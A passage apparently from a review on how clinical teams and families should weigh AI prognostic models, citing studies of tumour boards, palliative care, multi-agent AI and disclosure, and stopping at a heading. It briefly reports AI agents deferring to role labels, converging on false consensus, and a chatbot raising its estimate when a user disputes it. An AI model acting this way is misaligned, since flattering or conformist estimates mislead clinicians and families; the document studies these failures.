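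Trainees give their opinions before senior colleagues do, so that they don't simply repeat what their seniors say. To guard against wishful thinking, the team discusses the prognosis separately from the decision about treatment. It reports a good, uncertain or poor prognosis to relatives and the staff caring for the patient. "Good" means that the team expects consciousness to improve substantially, and "poor" means that it found no evidence to expect this.

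### How the Paris patients fared

The study included 349 patients, and the researchers learned the one-year outcome of 277. Rohaut and colleagues report these outcomes by prognosis:

| Team's prognosis | Patients | Died | Vegetative state | Conscious but dependent | Could be left alone for part of the day, or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 55 | 14 | 1 | 20 | 20 (36%) |
| Uncertain | 126 | 75 | 7 | 18 | 26 (21%) |
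| Poor | 96 | 80 | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Only about a third of patients with a "good prognosis" could be left alone even for part of the day, though a relative who hears that phrase may imagine the patient living independently. Patients with an "uncertain" prognosis could still recover this far, and they made up 26 of the 46 who did.

No patient with a poor prognosis recovered enough to be left alone, but staff withdrew treatment from about 61% of them, so the prognosis may have been partly self-fulfilling. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, excluding patients if staff had withdrawn treatment or the treatment decision was unknown. Of the 34 remaining patients with a poor prognosis, two were conscious after a year, but none could be left alone. With so few patients, the true chance of recovering enough to be left alone could still be as high as about 10%.

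The team seemed to do better when it had more kinds of test. It called 32.1% of prognoses uncertain when it had six or more kinds, compared with 57.5% when it had fewer. When it did commit to a prognosis, its accuracy was 84.3% with six or more and 66.1% with fewer.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because it came from the team giving far more poor prognoses. These made up 16% of the total when the team had at most three kinds of test and 60% when it had at least seven. Poor prognoses were right every time in both groups. The published percentages imply that good prognoses were right for four of 13 patients in the first group and two of six in the second. The extra tests may well have justified the additional poor prognoses, but such prognoses are the hardest to check because treatment may be withdrawn.

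The study evaluated the assessment as a whole. It had no comparison group in which the team met without the software or one physician interpreted the same results alone, so it can't show what discussing a model's output contributed. The researchers later trained a model on the team's markers, but nobody used it in the meetings. Its accuracy was 60%, similar to the team's 63.5%. It gave weight to the patient's age and the time since the injury, which seemed to have had little influence on the team. This suggests that such a model could be modestly useful for reminding a team of facts it might neglect while concentrating on brain recordings.

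### Starting a conversation or settling one

In palliative care, a team of two can predict survival about as well as a model. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) tested PiPS-B, a pair of models that use blood results and clinical observations, on patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. A doctor and a nurse separately estimated whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months. If they differed, they discussed the patient and agreed on an estimate. Their joint estimates were right for 914 of 1,484 patients, and PiPS-B was right for 910.

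When the joint estimates were wrong, they were usually too hopeful. A later analysis of the same study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), compared 1,831 of them with how long the patients lived. Of the 697 that were wrong, 503 were too optimistic. When the doctor and nurse agreed that a patient had "days" to live, they were right 82% of the time, but they had predicted this for only 38% of the patients who died within two weeks. A model could help such a team by drawing attention to patients whose decline the team has underestimated.

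*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a community hospital in St Louis where a model scored each patient's risk of dying or entering hospice care within 30 days. A member of the research team then messaged the physicians of up to four high-risk patients a day and encouraged them to discuss the patient's goals. Physicians documented such a discussion for 60% of these patients, compared with 16% of similar patients at three nearby hospitals. Before the alerts began, the rates were 16% at this hospital and 11% at the other three.

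After adjusting for that earlier difference, the alerts were associated with about five times the odds of a documented discussion (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.4). Deaths, readmissions and hospice referrals did not change significantly. This was not a randomised trial, and a personal message from a colleague might have led to more discussions even without a model.

The scores would have been a poor basis for limiting treatment. They averaged 0.44 among patients whose physicians received a message, but only 7% of those patients died within 30 days of admission. The comparison is not exact, because the score also covered entry to hospice care and the researchers had excluded some of the sickest patients. Still, a team that read 0.44 as a 44% chance of dying within a month would have been far too pessimistic.

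A team can use a prediction to prompt a conversation about the patient's wishes or to help decide whether to continue treatment. A model that ranks patients reasonably well is good enough to prompt the conversation. If the prediction is wrong, the early conversation takes some time and perhaps causes some distress, but the patient may value it anyway. To decide whether to continue treatment, the team needs a well-calibrated probability of the relevant outcome, based on current evidence, and it needs to know what the patient would accept.

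In a University of Pennsylvania study, *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), Parikh, Manz and colleagues gave clinicians at one practice lists of patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 30%. At a weekly meeting, the clinicians judged 100 of the 171 listed patients suitable for a conversation about their goals. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others, so the clinicians must have been weighing something else, perhaps whether the patient was ready to talk.

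*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* (Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues, 2025) reports what 19 oncologists, nurses and social workers in New York said about a planned tool of the same kind. Many welcomed it. One social worker thought it might temper the optimism of oncologists who had grown close to their patients. A nurse practitioner recalled a surgeon who wanted to amputate a limb from a man with very little time left, and thought an alert might prompt a surgeon to call the oncologist first. The clinicians also wanted to know how accurate the tool was and whether it accounted for new treatments.

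Another social worker wanted every member of the team to give patients the same message. That would spare families some confusion, but if the doctor, the nurse and the social worker all repeat the model's estimate, the family may think that three people reached it independently.

### Language models and tumour boards

A tumour board is a multidisciplinary team meeting about patients with cancer. Most studies compare language models with boards without using the models in a real meeting, but *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a working board in Mainz, Germany. Two small models running on an ordinary laptop made recommendations for 17 patients before the meeting. The board did not know in advance which patients these were, and it saw the recommendations only after making its own.

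The board changed one decision, adding an examination after a model flagged a finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. The ethics committee had allowed changes only when the board had overlooked or misjudged something, so the models had little chance to influence decisions where the options were closely balanced. The models also made errors that could have been serious. One misclassified a biopsy as an operation that had left some of the tumour behind. Board members reported potentially harmful information in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. Larger models would probably do better.

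One model chose the same first treatment as the board for only six of the 17 patients, and the other for only seven. Other studies report higher agreement. Two models agreed with a board on 84% and 92% of 25 simulated cases in *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* (2025). Agreement was generally between 60% and 70% in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (2026), which covers cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas.

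These percentages are weak evidence of the quality of the advice. In the study of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancers, the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions, so a program that always recommended chemotherapy, without reading any patient records, would have matched the board's type of treatment 72% of the time.

A board's decision can also be wrong. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and a German board with national guidelines on treatment after surgery for 30 patients. Each followed the guideline fully in 21 cases, but both did so in only 17. In four cases only ChatGPT followed it fully, and in another four only the board did. Scoring ChatGPT by its agreement with the board would count the first four cases against it. The guideline is an imperfect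 standard too, because a board may depart from it for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty.

Low agreement can also reflect caution. One of the Mainz models agreed with the board in only 10 of 17 cases on whether to aim for a cure, because in the other seven it made no clear recommendation and suggested more examinations. Similarly, the more cautious of two models in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (2026) agreed less with the board. An agreement rate can't show whether such caution is sensible or unhelpful. A model is most useful to a board when it identifies something the board has missed, which a model that always agreed could not do.

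Recorded meetings show how a discussion can improve a plan. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collected 611 cases from tumour board videos on YouTube. In one, the board considered giving more radiotherapy to the area where a man's prostate had been. After the radiation oncologist pointed out that the man had already received a large dose, the board decided to monitor him instead. When language models simulated whole meetings from the same case material, the best scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching the real board's conclusions, as judged by another AI model.

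### Why agreement among AI agents is not a second opinion

Some developers simulate a team meeting with several AI agents, each a language model with an assigned role such as "radiologist" or "surgeon". If all the agents agree, a clinician may feel that a team has checked the case.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 such discussions, in which AI teams of six designs answered questions from medical text and image datasets. Another AI model looked for faults in each discussion. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view instead of returning to the evidence. In 28.76%, the final answer relied on an agent's role instead of its evidence. In one example, two specialist agents kept their answer about a CT scan of the pelvis, but the system adopted a different answer because it came from the agent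 labelled "Radiology".

The AI auditor was somewhat too strict, wrongly reporting 48 faults and missing six in a sample of 400 items judged by three medical experts. Repeating a view is also harmless when the view is correct. But more discussion did not solve the problem. Reliance on an agent's role rose from 35.30% of the first attempts to combine the agents' views to 68.75% of the third. In 5.11% of cases, the team overruled a minority that had been right.

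One discussion shows how such a consensus can form. An agent chose the correct answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the team's final, unanimous answer was wrong. A human pathologist giving a second opinion would have looked at the image again.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine leading models 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, and all nine got 42.1% of them wrong. Some of these decisions came from published case reports, for which the "correct" answer was whatever the physician had done, however unusual. On the 1,586 questions based on guidelines, all nine were wrong 35.7% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, all nine would be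 wrong on only about 13% of questions, even if each model was wrong on 80%. Some of the shared failures may come from faulty questions, since another language model helped to write them, but the models clearly share many weaknesses.

A better design has each agent make its own assessment before it sees the others'. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for psychiatric follow-up. Its agents use data on sleep, activity and phone use to assess the outlook for depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems, and the system shows clinicians where the agents disagreed. The 22 clinicians who tried it found more concrete grounds for challenging its conclusions than they did with a single agent. Its accuracy was almost the same as that of assuming that no patient would change (67.3% against 67.2%), so its main benefit was making the reasoning easier to check.

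### How a human meeting can go wrong

People in a meeting can produce a false consensus too. Suppose five clinicians meet to discuss the man in the coma. On their own, they would put his chance of a good recovery at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The presenter begins by reporting the model's prediction of 15%, and each clinician moves towards it by the same proportion as the palliative care clinicians who received an algorithm's advice. Their estimates become roughly 23%, 29%, 35%, 40% and 46%.

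The average estimate has fallen from 50% to about 35%, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from 40 points to about 22. The group now seems more pessimistic and closer to agreement, although nobody has offered new evidence about the man.

Rank can have a similar effect. Once the senior consultant has said that patients like this never wake up, a trainee may not mention seeing the man's eyes follow his daughter across the room. The Paris team hears trainees first, which is an easy precaution, though Rohaut and colleagues did not test it separately.

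A meeting can also go wrong if nobody present knows the model's limits. If no one realises that the model's 15% prediction leaves out the later tests, the team may assume it reflects everything known on the third day.

### Presenting and recording the model's output

There seems to be no trial of who should present a model's output to a clinical team. A sensible choice is someone who knows how the hospital tested the model and has checked its inputs for the patient. The presenter should preferably not be the physician whose estimate the model contradicts, because that physician may be tempted to argue for one side. For the man in the coma, the presenter would explain which outcome the 15% refers to, what information the model leaves out and how well it has performed on local patients.

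The best time to show a team the model's prediction is probably after the members have written down their own estimates, which preserves their separate views, but before they agree on a prognosis. In Mainz, the board saw the models' recommendations only after it had decided. This kept the models from influencing its judgement, but a team that has just reached agreement may be reluctant to reopen the discussion.

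All the estimates should refer to the same outcome and date. The doctors and nurses in the PiPS2 study could compare their answers easily because both groups had chosen between days, weeks and months. The team should then discuss the reasons for any large differences, and those who have spoken least should speak first. The team should be free to conclude that the prognosis is "uncertain". As in Paris, the decision about treatment can wait for a separate discussion, unless the patient's condition makes it urgent.

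The record should show who thought what, and why. Zhu and colleagues recommend that AI teams show clinicians their votes, dissenting reasons and unresolved contradictions, which is good advice for human teams too. If a note reads only "team agrees, poor outlook", a later reader can't tell whether five people reached that view separately or four of them followed the first.

For the man in the coma, a useful note might read: "Day 3. Estimated chance of good recovery by discharge, before seeing the model's prediction: intensive care physician 50%, neurologist 40%, nurse 55%. Model (version 2, data from first hour only): 15%. Inputs checked, no errors found. Neurologist gives more weight to the 35 minutes without circulation. Prognosis uncertain. Repeat EEG and examination on day 5, then meet again."

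## What if the family disputes the prognosis?

The team recorded the man's prognosis as uncertain, but his wife and daughter have been asking when rehabilitation can start. Even the physician's estimate of 50% is bad news to them, and the model's estimate of 15% is worse. Beil and colleagues recommend getting another human opinion in disputes with surrogates too, but whether it helps depends on what the family is disputing.

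### Facts, values and trust

A second opinion suits disputes about the facts, because a neurologist can check the family's claim. For example, a daughter may report that her father squeezed her hand that morning. The neurologist can examine him while she watches, and see whether he squeezes when asked or only when something touches his palm. If he squeezes when asked, the staff have missed important evidence. If he doesn't, the daughter has at least seen the test for herself.

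A family can also accept the prognosis but value the outcome differently from the clinicians. The wife might agree that her husband has a 15% chance of a good recovery and insist that he would take that chance, or that he would rather live with a severe disability than die. Even if five neurologists agreed on the 15%, that would not show she was wrong. The best evidence of what he would want is what he has written or said. *Limitation of life sustaining therapy in disorders of consciousness* (Lissak and Young, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of patients in the United States have no written directive, so the surrogate usually has to infer what the patient would have wanted. If the daughter and her mother remember his wishes differently, the team may learn more about them from an old friend of his than from a neurologist.

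The family may instead distrust the clinicians or the software. The wife may suspect that the hospital wants the bed, or think that software should not be judging her husband. A second opinion helps here only if she considers the person giving it independent, and she may not if that person works in the same unit. *Achieving consensus advice for paediatricians and other health professionals*, which covers conflict with parents in children's hospitals, allows for a second opinion from inside or outside the hospital and suggests mediation if the family wants to move the child elsewhere. If the wife distrusts only the software, the physician can base the prognosis on the examination and tests alone, which loses little because the model used only data from the first hour.

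These disputes can sound the same. "He's a fighter" might mean that he will do better than other patients, that he would want to go on, or that the staff don't know him. One way to find out is to ask, "If we could be sure his chance was 15%, what would he want us to do?" If his wife says he would want to stop, she disputes the number, and a neurologist may be able to help. If she says he would want to continue, rechecking the number will not settle much.

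### When the family sides with the model

Suppose the estimates were the other way round, with the model at 50% and the physician at 15%. The family has a hopeful figure from the hospital's software and wants treatment to continue. The physician should check the model's inputs, the outcome it predicts and the evidence it lacks, just as they would if its estimate were pessimistic. If two independent signs of a poor outcome have appeared since the first hour, the 50% is out of date, and the physician can show the family why.

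If the checks find nothing wrong, the family has a good reason to ask for more time. Following a model that is too hopeful means days or weeks of treatment that does not help. But if the physician is too pessimistic and staff withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the wrong prognosis appears correct.

A family may also rely on a model that is more pessimistic than the staff. The man's brother might hear "15%" and ask the staff to stop treatment, because the man dreaded dependence. If the man would have refused further treatment even with a 50% chance, it doesn't matter whose estimate is better. But if he would have refused at 15% and accepted at 50%, his brother is asking for an irreversible decision based on a figure that leaves out three days of evidence. The physician should explain this and ask for time to repeat the tests.

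If staff mention a model only when it supports their view, they would give the family a reason to distrust both them and the model. Relatives may also bring their own prediction. If the daughter has described her father's case to a chatbot and received an estimate of 70%, the physician can ask what she typed. She probably did not include the EEG, and if she disputed the first answer, the chatbot may have raised its estimate without any new evidence. The conversation may still have given her a good question to ask.

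### What to tell the family about a model's estimate

Relatives need the same facts as a clinical team: which outcome and date the prediction refers to, what information the model used, and how it has performed on local patients. Staff also need to tell them why they agree or disagree with the prediction. They should explain that a "poor outcome" can mean severe disability as well as death.

Clinicians have two kinds of uncertainty to explain. Even if 15% is exactly right, nobody can tell whether this man will be among the 15 in 100 who recover. The model may also be poorly calibrated at this hospital or lack important facts, which could make the 15% wrong. A family that hears only about the first kind may think the number itself can't be wrong.

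For the man in the coma, the physician might say: "A computer program used information from the first hour after his heart stopped. It predicts that about 15 of 100 people like him would leave hospital with good brain function or only moderate disability. That prediction doesn't account for the fact that his pupils now react, or that his brain recording shows none of the worst patterns. I think his chance is closer to 50 in 100, and the neurologist thinks it is 40 in 100. We could all be wrong, and we will test him again in two days."

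Kusterbeck quotes Iserson's suggestion that hospital ethicists help develop standard conversations about AI for patients and families. A standard list of points would be useful, but a family that disputes the prognosis also needs to hear about the patient's own test results.

### Is there a duty to disclose?

All this assumes that the physician should mention the model. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems*, Hatherley (2024) rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose and argues that clinicians do nothing wrong if they don't mention systems that support their decisions. One example is software that predicts whether intensive care patients will die within 30 days.

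The first argument is that patients should be able to consent to the risks of using a model, which may work badly on new kinds of patients or be biased against some groups. Hatherley replies that a hospital should not use an unsafe model, or should give it only a very narrow role. Asking patients to accept the risk would shift responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer. Clinicians also have biases, and nobody expects them to warn patients about them.

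The second argument relies on patients having a right to refuse the use of AI. Ploug and Holm base this on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies will come to control diagnosis. Hatherley thinks this reasoning would justify too many refusals, since patients have rational concerns about many ways of organising health care and can't refuse them all. A right to refuse AI would also be hard to honour once machine learning is built into ordinary scanners.

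The third is that the use of AI is "material", meaning it matters enough to a patient's decision that consent isn't properly informed unless the patient knows about it. Findley and colleagues argue that information is likely to be material if it would lead many patients to decide differently. Hatherley responds with a comparison from the legal scholar Cohen, who asks in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) whether a physician must mention a model that helped prompt a recommendation of HIV-preventing drugs. Physicians also rely on half-remembered lectures and on how their last 30 patients fared, and they don't list these influences. Patients' preferences alone can't determine what is material either. Hatherley points out that in a homophobic society, that test would oblige gay doctors to disclose their sexuality.

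The last argument for disclosure is that it protects patients' autonomy, since models can contain value judgements and clinicians may be unable to explain an output. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured longer life over quality of life. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that clinicians can still discuss the options with the patient. If a clinician's only explanation is that "the AI said so", the model has had too much influence, and disclosing its use doesn't explain the output. Hatherley also fears that hospitals would claim to have done their duty because they told the patient about a model they should not have used.

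One reply, *Materiality and practicality*, agrees that disclosure should not be mandatory at the outset but disputes Hatherley's treatment of materiality. In DataEthics' *Do patients need to know when AI is part of their treatment*, Rune Kligenberg of the Danish National Center for Ethics argues that disclosure protects patients from harm, promotes autonomy and increases trust. The article applies this argument to serious decisions, including those based on outcome predictions.

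Hatherley's argument is convincing for software that works in the background and changes nothing the patient would care about, but it is weaker for a disputed prognosis. Unlike a half-remembered lecture, the AI produces a figure for this particular man, so it is closer to a neurologist who has assessed him and written "15%" in the notes. Most people would expect the physician to tell the wife about the neurologist's opinion if it could change her decision.

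Hatherley could answer that a physician need not repeat every opinion that turned out to be badly founded. That seems right, and it would cover a model's estimate that later tests have made obsolete. But if the disagreement remains after every check, and the man would have wanted to continue at 50% but not at 15%, his wife can't make an informed decision without knowing about it. The physician owes her an account of the unresolved disagreement, not just the fact that one of the estimates came from software.

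### How patients and families react

Families of unconscious patients seem to want such information. In *From fMRI to Family Meeting*, Bhardwaj, Edlow and Young (2026) studied advanced tests that can detect signs of awareness in people who seem unresponsive at the bedside. They interviewed 27 clinicians and 11 family members, according to a conference abstract of the study. Clinicians said they weighed clinical, prognostic and practical factors before offering such a test, whereas most family members thought clinicians were ethically obliged to offer it. Nearly everyone agreed that families must receive the results, even when the test was part of research.

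Most clinicians and relatives wanted staff to adapt the explanation to the family's understanding, background and readiness to hear it, and they valued openness about the tests' limits. About half of the 11 relatives said that results had affected decisions about care. This shows that results can affect such decisions, but the group is too small to show how often they do.

Clinicians gave more weight to positive results than to negative ones. This makes sense for a test of awareness, because a clear response is strong evidence that someone is aware, while a patient who doesn't respond may be asleep or deaf. It would be a mistake with a well-calibrated probability of recovery, because an estimate of 15% is still evidence that recovery is unlikely, and an estimate of 60% leaves a 40% chance that the patient won't recover.

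The best evidence on what happens when people learn of a disagreement comes from breast imaging. Irmici, Pesapane and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI results be disclosed in mammography reports?*, surveyed 600 women having mammograms in Milan. Each woman imagined that a radiologist had read her scan as normal. The researchers randomly assigned the women to four groups. One group heard nothing about AI, one heard that the AI agreed with the radiologist, and two heard that the AI had wrongly flagged the scan. One of those last two groups also received an explanation focused on how often AI raises false alarms.

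| | Comparison group | AI disagreed, no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the radiologist (out of 100) | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| Anxious | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Would seek a second opinion | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Would consider legal action | 38.7% | 60.7% |

With the explanation, the share who were anxious fell from 58.0% to 25.3%. More than 85% of women approved of AI whether or not it agreed with the radiologist.

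The women were answering about an imagined situation, and people do not always do what they predict. The high figure for legal action in the comparison group suggests that many who chose that answer would never call a lawyer. The differences between the groups are more informative. They suggest that hospitals should not send families a contradictory result without an explanation, for example through an online record that relatives can open before anyone has spoken to them. Explaining the disagreement would be harder for a prognosis, because the researchers had decided that the AI's flag was false, whereas nobody knows whether the 15% is too low.

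Hatherley wrote that there was no evidence of patients turning against clinicians who use algorithms. The women surveyed in Milan did trust the radiologist less, but apparently because the AI had contradicted the radiologist, not because they disliked AI. This supports the view that a disagreement is more material to patients than the mere use of software.

Older survey answers look much more favourable to physicians. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021) surveyed 229 patients in Cologne in early 2020, before language models were in common use. If a physician and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI, while 24.5% were undecided and the rest did not answer. Among only those who chose a side, 96.2% chose the physician. Patients also accepted AI less readily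 for more serious diseases.

Newer surveys with the same question are hard to find, and the Milan survey used a different one. The two results may be compatible, because the Cologne questionnaire did not offer a second opinion as an answer, and some patients who chose the physician might have preferred that option.

### The 2015 process for disputed treatment

When talking does not resolve a dispute, a hospital needs a fair procedure. Five critical-care societies published one in *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015) for cases where a patient or surrogate requests treatment that clinicians think they should not give.

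The statement separates futile treatment from potentially inappropriate treatment. As *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy on withdrawing and withholding life-sustaining interventions* explains, a treatment is strictly futile only if it cannot achieve its physical goal, such as an antibiotic given for bacteria known to resist it. Clinicians should not give it. A potentially inappropriate treatment has some chance of working, but clinicians have ethical reasons to object. Continuing a ventilator for a man with a 15% chance of a good recovery is clearly not futile, so any objection to it would have to go through the process for the second kind:

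1. Staff bring in expert consultants, such as ethicists or mediators, and keep negotiating.
2. They tell the surrogate how the process works.
3. They obtain a second medical opinion.
4. A hospital committee with members from several professions reviews the case.
5. Staff try to find another hospital willing to take the patient.
6. They tell the surrogate how to appeal to someone outside the hospital, such as a court.
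7. They carry out the resulting decision.

Only the third step is mainly a check on the medical judgement. The others give the surrogate advice, a hearing and a chance to go elsewhere, which makes sense when the dispute is about values. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units*, a summary of the statement, advises caution because there are generally no clear rules about which treatments are wrong, and because the patients are vulnerable, have little choice of clinician and can rarely go elsewhere. An offer of a transfer may therefore not lead to one.

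According to *Physicians’ perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease*, the statement gives no guidance on how large a chance of success would justify the requested treatment. Even with a more accurate model, a committee would still have to decide whether a 15% chance is enough.

The statement does not address AI. A committee could apply it to a case involving a model, but would have to decide whether the second physician sees the model's estimate first and who explains the model's limits. In Kusterbeck's article, Iserson suggests that when clinicians and AI disagree, another clinician or a different AI program should review the result, according to how confident each side was. That would help with a disputed fact, but it does not involve the family.

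In practice, staff may avoid the formal process by doing what the family asks. In interviews for *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment*, nurses and physicians described following a surrogate's request for resuscitation even when they thought it futile. Some would attempt it only briefly. One physician preferred this to leaving relatives with guilt at not having spoken up for the patient. The motive is kind, but relatives have not agreed to a brief attempt if they don't know it will be brief.

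The process also covers only requests for treatment that staff oppose, not cases where a brother wants to stop treatment and the physician wants to continue.

### Martha's Rule

England has a quicker route for a problem other than a disputed prognosis. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can call a dedicated number if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died at 13 in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital. Her family had raised concerns about her condition, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. After a call, NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* requires a clinician who is not directly responsible for the patient's care to review the patient or arrange for the right person to do so. The reviewer must listen to whoever raised the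 concern and explain the outcome to them. Staff must also ask patients at least daily how they are feeling.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule* states that the rule "is not a second opinion", which is a separate arrangement for questioning a diagnosis or treatment plan. News reports sometimes describe the rule as a right to a second opinion, including Black Country Radio's *Martha's Rule to be extended to A&E departments in England* (2026). The man's wife could call under Martha's Rule if his breathing was getting worse and nobody came. If she disagreed with the 15% estimate, she should ask for a second opinion instead.

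Callers used Martha's Rule more than 19,000 times between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 calls in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS hospital trusts must offer it to acute inpatients by the end of March 2027, and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. NHS England's more detailed figures cover 16,160 calls up to May 2026, 72% of them from relatives and carers. Of the 4,986 calls about acute deterioration, 2,965 led to a change in treatment, including 664 transfers to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care.

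Neither NHS England's description of the scheme nor its standards mention AI. However, the data include cases where people disagreed with a much simpler prediction tool, the early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are deteriorating. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* covers 2,255 deterioration calls for which staff had already recorded a score. In 1,816 of them (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. Yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment, compared with 82% of the calls where the score would have triggered a review.

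So a reassuring score was a poor reason to ignore someone who was worried enough to call. We can't tell from these figures how often worried relatives are right, because the figures include calls from staff and cover only calls about acute deterioration, which made up 29% of relatives' calls and 60% of staff calls. A change in treatment also does not prove that the patient was in danger, and in 57 cases the change was a move to end-of-life care.

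In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule: A valuable patient safety tool facing new challenges* (2026), an anonymous nurse writes that as awareness has grown, more people call about complaints and waiting times, and asks for suitable routes for those concerns. Families who dispute a prognosis also need their own route. Otherwise, they may use the emergency number because it is the only number advertised.

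### A time-limited trial

A family and staff who disagree about the prognosis may still agree to a time-limited trial. Treatment continues for a set period, such as two weeks, and then everyone reviews the decision using signs of success or failure they agreed on at the start. Lissak and Young describe it as a way to stabilise the patient, give full treatment and get a clearer picture of the likely course.

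For the man in the coma, staff and family could agree on full treatment until day 14, with a first review on day 7. They might take it as a sign of success if he obeys a simple command in two separate examinations after sedatives have worn off. They might take it as a sign of failure if he has two independent indicators of a poor outcome under the European guidelines, or develops a serious new complication. The physician in charge could carry out the reviews with a neurologist who had not made one of the earlier estimates, and with the wife and daughter present. The reviews would not use the first-hour model, because its inputs, and therefore its 15% estimate, will be the same on day 14.

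A trial can settle a dispute about what to do even if the two sides never agree on a probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of patients who will make a good recovery obey a command by day 7, compared with 10% of those who will not. For someone who starts at 50%, the chance of a good recovery after the man obeys a command becomes:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

The table gives the other results, assuming the same rates in the second week for patients who have not yet obeyed a command:

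| What happens | Chance for someone who started at 50% | Chance for someone who started at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| He obeys a command by day 7 | 86% | 51% |
| He has not obeyed by day 7 | 31% | 7% |
| He has not obeyed by day 14 | 16% | 3% |

If the man would have wanted at least a 25% chance, both sides would favour continuing after success by day 7. Without success, they would still disagree on day 7 but both would favour stopping by day 14, which is a reason to agree on two weeks instead of one. If he would have accepted a 10% chance, they would still disagree on day 14 and might need a longer trial. If his wife believes he would want treatment however small the chance, the dispute isn't about the prognosis and no result will settle it.

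The length also depends on what staff intend to conclude. Lissak and Young cite a 2018 American guideline that advises waiting 28 days before telling the surrogate of a patient with a disorder of consciousness that the prognosis is universally poor. By that standard, two weeks is early. The European guidelines on cardiac arrest allow a poor prognosis much sooner, but only when independent signs support it. If the man's tests are still inconclusive on day 14, the physician can tell his wife that his chances have fallen, but should not say that there is no hope.

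The review date should be a time to decide whether to continue treatment, not a date on which it automatically stops. Staff should write down the agreed signs, because people hoping for recovery can easily see a flicker of the eyelids as success, and people expecting death can dismiss a real response.

Waiting may prolong pain or distress that the man can't report. It also prolongs his family's uncertainty, perhaps while they miss work and pay for travel. Someone else may need the bed. After two or three weeks, a patient who still needs a ventilator often needs surgery to place a breathing tube in the neck and a feeding tube in the stomach. Lissak and Young suggest using this point to check that treatment still fits the patient's values.

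The trial's most serious drawback is that it may change which choices remain. While the man depends on a ventilator, withdrawing it would probably lead to a fairly quick death. Lissak and Young write that this can make relatives feel they must decide before the opportunity passes. If he later breathes unaided but never regains awareness, the remaining choice may be whether to stop artificial food and fluids. They cite a study of 51 relatives of patients with long-term disorders of consciousness, some of whom found that prospect so disturbing that they continued treatment they believed the patient would have refused. The physician should tell the wife about this possibility before she agrees to the trial.

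## Who is responsible when the model is followed or overruled?

Suppose the estimates were reversed, with the model at 50% and the physician at 15%. After the trial of treatment, staff withdraw the man's ventilator and he dies. His wife learns about the model's estimate and sues. The court has to decide whether the physician acted reasonably, and the model's estimate is part of the evidence. It does not have to decide which estimate was better.

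### The standard of care

In negligence law, the standard of care is what a reasonably competent person in the same role would have done. Whoever sues must prove that the clinician fell below this standard and that the failure caused the harm. In English law, as Berz explains, a doctor meets the standard by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper (the *Bolam* case, 1957), as long as that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997). Two doctors can therefore make opposite decisions about the same patient without either being negligent, and a prognosis is not negligent just because it turns out to be wrong.

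Different people apply the standard in different countries. American lay juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side, whereas German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

In England, the wife would have to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If her husband's chance of a good recovery was 15%, or even exactly 50%, she could not show that he would probably have recovered well. She might more easily show that he would have lived longer.

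A recorded AI warning can still damage a clinician's defence, because it suggests that the harm was foreseeable and that the information was available before the decision. If a respected body has endorsed the tool, the clinician also needs to explain rejecting its output, much as they would explain departing from a clinical guideline. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the stored images, so a lawyer may be able to find the warning easily.

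### What simulated jurors decided

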